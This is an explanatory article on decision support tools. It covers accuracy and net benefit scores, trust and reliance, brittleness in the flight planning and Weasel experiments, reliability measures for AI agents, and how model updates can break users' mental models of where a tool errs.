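# Brittleness, Loss of Trust and Abandonment in Decision Support Tools

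## Decision support tools and what accuracy leaves out

A decision support tool is software that recommends, predicts or warns while a person makes the decision. Developers usually judge these tools by how often they are right on a set of test cases. A tool that scores well can still fail suddenly in conditions its designers did not foresee (brittleness). Its users may also stop trusting it, and they or their employer may eventually stop using it (abandonment). Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked since at least the 1970s how trust affects the use of automatic equipment.

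Medicine has many decision support tools. One is ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. The surgeon uses this estimate to choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. In aviation, conflict-alert software warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The controller decides which of them to turn, or judges the alert mistaken and does nothing. A team that maintains a large program may run each proposed change through a tool that marks the lines most likely to contain a fault, and a programmer then decides whether to accept the change. The surgeon, the controller and the programmer are operators, meaning people who use the tool's output in their work.

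Full automation takes the decision away from the operator. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. Software can also do less than this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI in aviation into four levels. Level 0 software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Decision support tools belong at level 1, where software assists a person who decides. At level 2 it takes decisions or actions itself under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

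The boundary is less firm than a numbered scale suggests, because a person with no time to think decides very little. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it informs a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it, and lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. It may still be decision support in the ordinary sense, since a clinician gives the order, even though the clinician has little part in the decision.

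### What the scores measure

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) calculated the usual performance scores for ADNEX using the records of 894 women whose data had not been used to develop it. They counted a woman as high risk if ADNEX estimated her probability of cancer at 10 per cent or more. This threshold is deliberately low because it reflects a judgment that the benefit of operating on a cancer is nine times the harm of advanced surgery on a benign tumour.

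| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| High risk according to ADNEX | 414 | 164 |
| Low risk according to ADNEX | 20 | 296 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right, here 710 out of 894, or 0.79. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the tool puts at high risk, here 414 out of 434, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it puts at low risk, here 296 out of 460, or 0.64. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen woman without cancer. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1; ADNEX scored 0.91. These measures describe a tool's performance dimension, which is how often it is right on average.

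Accuracy can mislead even as an average. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a tool that labels every patient healthy is 99 per cent accurate but misses every case. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low, sensitivity rose but accuracy fell markedly. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as one error each, whereas the 10 per cent threshold implies that the missed cancer is nine times as bad. The corrected tool therefore scored lower even though it was better for the surgeon's purpose.

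Net benefit, a measure that the same paper recommends, takes the nine-to-one judgment into account. It is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives, with the false positives multiplied by the odds of the threshold (0.1/0.9, or one ninth). ADNEX scores 0.44, while giving all 894 women the advanced operation would score 0.43. Compared with operating on everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women needless advanced surgery but misses 20 cancers. At nine to one, sparing those 296 women counts as much as detecting about 33 cancers, so the net gain is equivalent to detecting about 13 more cancers. This is a smaller gain than most readers would guess from an AUROC of 0.91.

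All these scores, net benefit included, average over cases. ADNEX made 184 errors in the 894 cases. Suppose they were spread evenly over the hospitals that took part, or suppose instead that most of them came from a single clinic with a new ultrasound machine. Accuracy is 0.79 either way, though for the surgeons at that clinic the tool would be close to useless. The AUROC averages over pairs of patients and gives no more help in finding where the errors fall. Several kinds of failure can therefore coexist with a good average:

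- The tool fails suddenly when conditions depart from those its designers foresaw, a weakness for which engineers have separate, formal measures of reliability.
- The same question gets different answers on different days.
- The supplier changes the tool without notice, and errors appear in cases where operators had learnt to rely on it.
- The stated confidence is wrong: of the answers to which the tool attaches 90 per cent confidence, only 60 per cent are correct.
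- The answer comes late, or the system is down when the operator needs it.
- The tool fits the work badly, for instance by giving sound advice on a decision that somebody made an hour ago.

Badly stated confidence is the easiest of these to demonstrate. If every ADNEX probability is divided by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, the AUROC stays at 0.91 because the order of the patients does not change. But no woman would reach the 10 per cent threshold, and a surgeon who followed the tool would choose the conservative operation for all 434 women with cancer. ADNEX's actual probabilities were also too low, though much less so, and the group had 23 per cent more malignant tumours than those probabilities implied.

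It is also not enough for the probabilities to match what happens. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can predict well after deployment and still make patients worse off if its predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, a model gives a patient a poor outlook, so the doctor withholds a treatment, the patient does badly, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

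### From a failure to the end of use

The usual worry is that when a tool fails, its operator will notice, trust it less, rely on it less, and then stop using it. Each step is a separate claim about what people do, and it may not follow from the one before.

Writers have used "trust" more loosely than any other word in that chain. Lee and See reviewed its definitions in *Trust in automation* (2004) and found it described as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of risk that results from acting. They defined it as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and for a decision support tool it means acting on the output in a particular case. Lee and See take the connection between attitude and behaviour from the psychologists Ajzen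 and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a machine, and a researcher who defines trust as reliance cannot tell those effects from the effect of trust.

Reliance concerns one case at a time, while continued use is whether an operator who has started using a tool still consults it over weeks and months. Abandonment is the end of use, and it can result from an operator's habit or an organisation's decision.

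Suppose a hospital ward has software that scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration. The night nurse thinks the scores are worthless, but she calls a doctor whenever one passes a set level because hospital rules require it. The day nurse thinks highly of the software, but he has nine patients and the score is four screens deep in the records system, so on most shifts he never gets to it. A manager who read only the usage log would conclude that the night nurse trusts the tool and the day nurse has given up on it. A questionnaire about trust would suggest the opposite. Lee and See allow for cases like the day nurse's, noting that operators may lack the time to engage automation they trust and intend to use, or that the effort may outweigh the benefit.

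People's reported trust in a tool can also fail to predict how much they rely on it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) put 17 active-duty military aviators through four trials of a simulated flying exercise in which automation was available for four subtasks. They varied its reliability between 70 and 90 per cent. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this particular automation, both measured by questionnaire, predicted how much they used it, though a study of 17 people could easily miss a moderate effect of trust. Use did vary with the kind of subtask, and aviators under a heavier mental load more often followed a prompt to switch the automation on. Each additional 10 per cent of the time with automation engaged was associated with a task score 1.06 points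 higher.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a broader review, also found that published correlations between the two were quite low on average. These correlations compare different people, so they mean that an operator who trusts a tool more than another operator does will not necessarily depend on it more. They don't show whether an operator relies on a tool less after her own trust in it falls, which must happen if brittleness is to cause abandonment through loss of trust.

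The other links can also fail. An operator can notice an error only if she gets ground-truth feedback, meaning that she later learns what the correct answer was. A surgeon who removes a tumour gets this from the pathology report, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient went to another hospital the next day. An operator who does notice the error may blame the input data, or may have expected such errors all along, and so have no reason to trust the tool less. Even if her trust falls, she may keep relying on the tool because she sees no alternative. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failure to recognise that both automated and manual means are available among the causes of poor choices about automation. And an analyst who no longer relies on a forecast may still open it every morning and overrule it.

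Operators can also lose trust in a tool without seeing it fail. Lee and See's model includes reputation and gossip among the influences on trust. And people can stop using a tool they still trust, for example when their organisation cancels it because the licence costs too much.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

When operators stop using a tool, that is a problem only if the tool was helping them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms the field still uses to discuss this. They define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring the machine properly. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and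 Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See also report that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Designers and managers, not operators, commit abuse of automation when they automate a function and install the result without due regard for how it will affect human performance. Parasuraman and Riley add that such abuse can lead to misuse and disuse by operators.

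Misuse and disuse both depend in part on how well an operator's trust matches what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Whether the night nurse's trust is well calibrated depends on how good the risk scores are. If they are as poor as she believes, her trust is well calibrated and the hospital's rule forces her into overreliance, which is abuse by the managers who wrote the rule. If the scores are good, she trusts them too little, and only the rule keeps her from disuse.

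## Brittleness: sudden failure outside expected conditions

Scores like those on the night nurse's ward may be good for most patients and worthless for a few. Suppose the developers built the software from the records of adults, and the hospital later opens the ward to teenagers. If the scores then go badly wrong while the screen looks the same, the software is brittle, meaning that it fails abruptly in conditions its designers did not foresee.

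The opposite of brittleness is graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually, with warning, as conditions worsen. An analogue television picture grows snowier as the signal weakens, which prompts the viewer to move the aerial, whereas a digital picture stays clear until the signal falls below a threshold, then breaks up and freezes. Failure in a decision support tool can be worse because it is harder to notice than a frozen picture. A risk score for a patient whom the software cannot handle looks like any other risk score.

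### What the word covers

In the 1980s and 1990s, "brittleness" mainly described expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, traced the brittleness of these programs, and of optimisation software, to incomplete models of the world and fallible problem-solving methods. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, define the term more narrowly, calling a tool brittle when something missing from its model affects the right answer. Since every model leaves things out, they expect every decision support tool to be brittle in some situations.

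*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) lists four causes of brittleness. Designers cannot anticipate every scenario. They may knowingly use an oversimplified model, either to save time or money or because the technology allows nothing better. They may misjudge how their own system will behave in some situations, or they may fail to implement the design correctly. Designers therefore sometimes know about a limitation that operators have never been told about.

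Machine learning researchers more often use the positive term, robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it by whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when operating conditions deviate from normal. One of the paper's examples is a program that fails because a database starts returning its columns in a different order. Nobody wrote out the rules that a trained model follows, so testers seldom have a missing rule to find. They look for brittleness by changing the inputs and counting the errors.

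David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprises, applies the term "brittleness" to people and machines together. He calls a system brittle if its performance collapses suddenly when events push it past the limits of what it can handle. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch at those limits. By this definition, a ward with a brittle tool is not itself brittle if someone notices that the scores have gone wrong and can work without them.

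A tool that is right 60 per cent of the time in all conditions is inaccurate but not brittle, because its accuracy never drops suddenly. Brittleness also differs from drift, in which conditions slowly move away from the data that the developers used, as when a clinic's patients grow older year by year. Accuracy then declines over months, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at intervals to detect this. Drift can still end in a brittle failure if the slow change reaches a point where accuracy drops suddenly. An attacker makes a tool fail on purpose by choosing its inputs, whereas a brittle tool can fail without anyone intending it.

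Average accuracy can hide brittleness and even reward it. Tool A is right in 90 per cent of familiar cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Tool B is right in 80 per cent of familiar cases and 76 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 30 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, the averages are:

- Tool A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 per cent
- Tool B: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 76 = 78.8 per cent

A buyer who compares averages will pick A unless unfamiliar cases make up more than about 38 per cent of the total. But A trails by 16 points in unfamiliar cases, where operators have the least experience of their own to rely on.

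Which tool is better depends partly on whether the operator can recognise unfamiliar cases. Suppose that, working alone, she would be right in 70 per cent of them. If she can recognise them and sets A aside when they arise, she and the tool together are right in 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84 per cent of cases, well above what she would get by following B. If she cannot recognise them and follows A throughout, she does worse in unfamiliar cases than she would with no tool. Much of the harm in brittleness therefore comes from the lack of warning, and less from the drop in accuracy.

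### Pilots and a planner that took forecasts as fact

Layton, Smith and McCoy built the Flight Planning Testbed to study how experienced people work with a tool that has a gap of this sort. The program helped a crew change route in flight, for example to avoid a storm. It showed the weather on a map and calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes for up to four routes. Its gap was that it treated weather forecasts as certain, so it counted a route as clear even if the route passed just outside a storm's forecast position.

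Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, took part. Each spent about an hour and a half learning one of three versions of the program and then planned the same four flights. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route point by point, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time. The request version could also search for a route. The pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the program found the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both functions and also displayed its own route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan. That route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

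The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested for brittleness, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the program produced an eastern route that passed between two severe storm cells. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells might have merged. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program produced a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered much better. The automatic version displayed the eastern route.

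| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, the longer account that Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote for NASA, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four of ten pilots in one group and one of ten in the other. Even if the two versions made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about three times in ten (by Fisher's exact test), so the counts alone are weak evidence that the design had an effect.

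Better evidence comes from what the pilots said aloud as they worked and from the first flight, which went from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. Of the 20 whose version could search for a route, 18 took the one the program found. Only 2 of the 10 who sketched their own routes chose that one, while 6 kept farther from the storm. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

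Layton and colleagues traced the difference in pilots' judgments to a single point on the map. A pilot who drew his route leg by leg had to enlarge the map there to choose the next leg. He saw how close the shorter leg ran to the storm and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who looked at a finished route on the national map mostly concluded that it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable on that occasion. The researchers admit that they also overlooked the forecast's uncertainty on this flight, though they had built the program and knew its weakness.

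On the flight to San Antonio, the same inattention to uncertainty became dangerous. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out alternatives to its suggestion. Several produced the western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then fell back on the eastern route, apparently without asking how reliable the forecast was on that side. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow a label. It suggests that the pilots had stopped thinking, but they thought hard about a problem that the program had already framed for them.

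Removing the suggestions would also have led to some poor routes. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, 4 of the 10 sketchers went south around a storm and into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and taking 8 minutes longer than on the northern route. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind display. Of the 20 pilots whose version could search, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route without the program suggesting it, because he picked each waypoint by looking only at the next stretch of weather.

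Brittleness first did harm here because pilots accepted the program's advice, not because they stopped using it. They liked the program, and one of them, imagining it in airline operations, said, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." The pilots planned on a screen and never flew the routes they chose. A real crew on the eastern route would have discovered the mistake between the two storms, but the experiment could not show whether a bad outcome like that would have changed the pilots' minds.

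*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress. The shares of 10, 30 and 40 per cent are for the pilots alone. Drawing on both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's thinking affects how she sees the situation as well as how she judges the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence her towards a poor decision. Designers typically deal with brittleness by having a person make the final decision, and the experiments show that this safeguard depends heavily on what the tool does beforehand.

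Hayes and colleagues looked for the same effect in another field, with less alarming results. Their program, Weasel, lists the courses of action an enemy force might take, given the terrain and the available intelligence. Eighteen members of the US armed forces used it on three scenarios. In one scenario, Weasel's list was brittle because it left out every plan in which the enemy guarded all the approaches. Two expert judges gave that list a very poor score. But the users' own answers were no worse on average with Weasel than without it.

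Some users copied Weasel's omission. Hayes and colleagues report three such users in one place and five in another, compared with one user who made the same mistake unaided. Three of the five were experts. The flight-planning results had suggested that people resist a bad suggestion better if they work on the problem first, but four of the five had drawn up their own lists before they saw Weasel's. Users began that way in two of the three procedures, so four in five is roughly what one would expect if the order made no difference. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from working on the problem first.

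Hayes and colleagues suggest that the form of the failure matters. Weasel gave an incomplete list that a user could add to, while the flight planner gave a single risky route. Their suggestion seems plausible, though the two studies also differed in their tasks, users and scoring.

### Measures of reliability

An organisation would rather discover a tool's limits in testing than through its operators. Rabanser and colleagues offer a set of twelve measures for this purpose. They designed the measures for AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Agents act where decision support tools advise, but most of the measures need only a set of tasks with known answers and so apply to advice as well. The measures fall under four headings, which the researchers took from practice in aviation, nuclear power, the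 car industry and process control:

- Consistency: whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness: whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how much harm its failures do.

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. The score is then

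C = the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when a task succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds on half its runs scores 0.

Two tools can both be right 80 per cent of the time but differ in consistency (C). If one always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, its probability of being right (p) is either 1 or 0 on each task, so C = 1. If the other fails at random, p = 0.8 on every task, so C = (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Only with the first tool could an operator learn which tasks to handle herself.

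Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times, which inflates the score of an erratic tool. On about a third of tasks, all five runs of the random tool would have the same outcome, and its average score would be about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

A highly consistent tool can still be brittle. The Flight Planning Testbed searched for the shortest route within fixed limits, so every pilot who asked for a route to San Antonio with no turbulence or precipitation got the same bad answer. Consistency is also not always desirable, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool should vary its answers.

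Robustness is a ratio:

R = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy in changed conditions ÷ baseline accuracy).

The ratio is capped at 1, so a tool gets no extra credit for doing better after the change. Tool A, which fell from 90 to 60 per cent, scores 0.67, and Tool B, which fell from 80 to 76 per cent, scores 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the ratio separately for technical faults such as a failed connection, for format changes such as a new way of writing dates, and for instructions reworded without a change of meaning.

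This ratio measures how far performance falls, but not how suddenly. One tool might lose accuracy steadily as conditions worsen, while another might hold at 90 per cent and then fail abruptly. If both are at 60 per cent when the tester measures them, they get the same score. To distinguish gradual decline from sudden failure, the tester would have to repeat the test at several levels of disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues used one level of each type of disturbance, for instance injecting faults with a probability of 20 per cent.

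Graceful degradation also requires warning the operator of likely failures, and the predictability measures help assess this. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. A tool needs both. If it is right 80 per cent of the time and attaches 80 per cent confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its operator cannot use the scores to decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which reflects both qualities, as their overall measure of predictability. It is based on the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

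The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a set rule and the average severity of the violations. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but leave safety out. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would still get a good overall score.

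### Tests on fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers repeated every task five times, gave the models five rewordings of each instruction, and asked them to rate their own confidence after finishing.

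Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so a model that could solve a task often failed the same task on another run. The models tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always use the same one.

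Most models coped well with technical faults and changed formats. They differed widely in how well they handled reworded instructions, which could be as simple as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that models handle real faults gracefully but struggle with phrasing. The contrast may be partly due to the tests, since the researchers concede that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

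Calibration improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly strong in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An operator could therefore estimate a new model's overall error rate better but still be no better at identifying individual errors on open-ended problems. The newest models also broke fewer safety rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

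These results come from a narrow set of tests. The researchers discarded airline tasks with faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions, which left 26 of the original 50. Most models seemed better calibrated afterwards, because a faulty key makes a confident correct answer look like overconfidence. The researchers tested each set of tasks with a single scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, and another scaffold might give different results. They used a language model to judge safety violations. They also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could. Some tasks go better with that randomness on, so the consistency they measured may be higher than users would see.

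Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from capability. They grant that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder tasks.

The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than this reply allows. A tool with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)² on outcome consistency in the long run. That floor is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent, so very high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. Accuracy sets no such floor for robustness, because a tool could be right 99 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 40 per cent of the time after a change. Developers who expect such a capable model to do well in unfamiliar conditions too would still have to measure its robustness by testing it there.

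Rabanser and colleagues worry less about tools whose output a person reviews before it takes effect. They consider an inconsistent suggestion from such a tool "merely annoying, not dangerous", because it has to pass through human judgment, and they think moderate reliability may be enough. The San Antonio flight gives reason to doubt this for brittle suggestions. All ten pilots with the automatic version could refuse the program's route, and nine worked out alternatives, but four still chose to fly between the storms.

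## Inconsistent answers and updates that change where a tool errs

An operator can make up for a tool's errors if she has some idea of where they occur. She learns this case by case, by seeing what the tool gets right and wrong, and researchers call the resulting understanding her mental model of the tool. If the nurse on the deterioration ward learns that the risk scores run too high for patients just back from surgery, she can discount those scores and act on the rest. If the same number of false scores occurred at random among patients, she would learn only to be a little suspicious of every score.

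Even a user with a good mental model of a tool can fail to predict its errors. The tool may answer the same question differently on different days, which leaves no stable pattern to learn, or the supplier may replace it with a version that errs in other places.

### Learning a pattern of errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people form mental models by having them play a game. The player works on an assembly line and decides whether each object is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, which the player can accept. The player can instead press a "Compute" button that always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns $0.04, and accepting a wrong one costs $0.16. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so players couldn't get better at spotting defects. They could only learn to recognize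 when Marvin was wrong, which followed a rule such as "wrong on small circles".

With these rewards, a tool is worth more if its errors follow a pattern that players can recognise. Suppose Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time. A player who accepts every answer earns an average of 0.8 × $0.04 − 0.2 × $0.16, which is zero. A player who always computes also earns zero. But a player who knows which objects Marvin gets wrong, and computes only those, earns an average of 0.8 × $0.04 = $0.032 a case. If the errors followed no pattern, no player could earn more than zero on average by using Marvin. The penalty is harsh to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a milder penalty, a tool with patternless errors would be worth something, but less than an equally accurate tool whose errors people can recognise.

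As players learnt over the rounds, their earnings moved closer on average to the best possible. The log of one worker, for whom Marvin erred on small circles, shows how uneven this learning was. She first learnt to override Marvin on small red circles. Then she lost money on small blue ones, learnt to override those too, and made another mistake on a red one before she realised that colour made no difference. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

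A player's rule for when to distrust the tool can be too broad or too narrow. If the tool errs only on small circles, a player who distrusts it on all small shapes will reject good advice, a small-scale form of disuse, while one who distrusts it only on small red circles will accept bad advice about small blue ones.

Workers found some patterns harder to learn, scoring lower when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one and when the objects had more visible features that might have mattered. They also did worse when the errors were partly random. In some versions Marvin erred on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, but the share of workers making the best choice still rose over time. In another version Marvin also erred on 15 per cent of the objects outside the rule, and the share making the best choice stayed close to half. The rewards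 may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule then earned only 0.85 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.01 on average, so even a worker who had worked out the rule gained little from using it.

Results from the game probably overstate people's ability to learn. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed honest players who never found the pattern. Players learnt the result of each decision immediately, whereas many operators wait weeks to find out whether a decision was right, or never do. Other evidence is scarce, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

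### Updates that break a mental model

An operator's mental model describes one version of a tool, so an update can suddenly make that mental model wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduces this problem with the example of a doctor who uses a tool to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The tool is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but errs on elderly patients. Although the tool is more accurate overall, the doctor will now make mistakes with patients she used to get right.

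Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where she trusted the old version and it was right. A developer with thousands of users cannot track what each of them trusts. The researchers therefore also define a stricter standard, under which the new version must be right wherever the old one was, whoever trusted it. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes to this standard:

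C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, while a score of 0 would mean the new version fails in every case the old one got right.

Like accuracy, the score gives every case equal weight. In the doctor's example, the new version errs in only 2 per cent of cases, so C cannot be lower than 93 ÷ 95, or 0.98. Even with a score that high, all the new errors could concern the patients for whom she no longer checks the tool's advice.

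To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game again, with 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and an update at round 75 raised this to 85 per cent. For one group of players, the update left the rule behind Marvin's errors unchanged. For a second group the update was compatible, so if Marvin had been wrong on blue squares, it might now be wrong only on small blue squares. For a third group the update changed the rule so that Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right.

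Players who received the compatible update earned more than they would have without it. Those who received the incompatible update earned less than players whose Marvin stayed at 80 per cent, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their earnings dropped after the update and then levelled off again.

The table below uses the rewards to calculate how large such a loss could be. The calculation is idealised and does not use the study's data. It assumes that the player knows exactly where the old version erred, and it compares the two extreme cases for where the new version's errors could fall.

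| Situation | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Earnings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0% | $0.032 |
| All errors fall where the player trusted Marvin; same habits | 65% | 15% | $0.002 |
| All errors fall inside the old error region; same habits | 80% | 0% | $0.032 |
| All errors fall inside the old error region; player learns what has improved | 85% | 0% | $0.034 |

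In the second row, the player still accepts 80 per cent of the recommendations, but that 80 per cent now consists of 65 per cent that are right and 15 per cent that are wrong, so she earns 0.65 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.002. Her earnings have fallen almost to zero even though the tool is more accurate.

The possible gain from the update is tiny by comparison. Five more percentage points of accuracy can add at most $0.002 a case, and one percentage point of new errors among the recommendations she accepts costs just as much.

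An incompatible update does only temporary harm if the player gets feedback, because she will also reach $0.034 once she works out the new errors. But each case she handles with her old habits costs her $0.03, which takes 15 cases at the improved rate to win back. To come out ahead over the remaining 75 rounds, she would have to learn the new pattern of errors within about five rounds of the update, and on average she would not see the first new error until about the seventh. Frequent updates could therefore leave her permanently behind, even if each one made the tool more accurate.

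The game shows that people who have learned where a tool errs can lose money by relying on that knowledge after an update. Players could have stopped using Marvin and computed every object themselves, but Bansal and colleagues report the update's effect on earnings, which does not show whether anyone did.

### Compatibility in trained models

The researchers had chosen the rules for Marvin's errors themselves. To see whether ordinary training produces compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on real data from three fields. They trained the "old" classifier on 200 examples and the "new" one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The new classifier had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.14. The compatibility scores were low:

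| Task | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.40 | 0.76 |

A compatibility score of 0.40 means that the new classifier was wrong in 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right. With a score that low, the new classifier could match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right in at most 62.5 per cent of cases. Bansal and colleagues report AUROC, which can rise while accuracy falls, so the mortality result may partly reflect each classifier's cutoff between yes and no. A 25-fold increase in training data is also a bigger change than many routine updates. The results still show that better ranking of cases does not guarantee compatibility.

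There is a technical remedy. Developers train a classifier by minimising its loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the true answers. The usual loss takes no account of what an earlier version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a second term for this, which they call dissonance:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss. D equals L for cases the old version got right and zero for the others. The developer chooses the weight λ. If λ is 1, an error in a case the old version got right counts double.

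The researchers varied λ and found that they could usually make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of predictive performance, but that further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. They also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's predictions, which worked less well because it copied the probabilities of a weaker model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users to try to lose less accuracy for the same compatibility.

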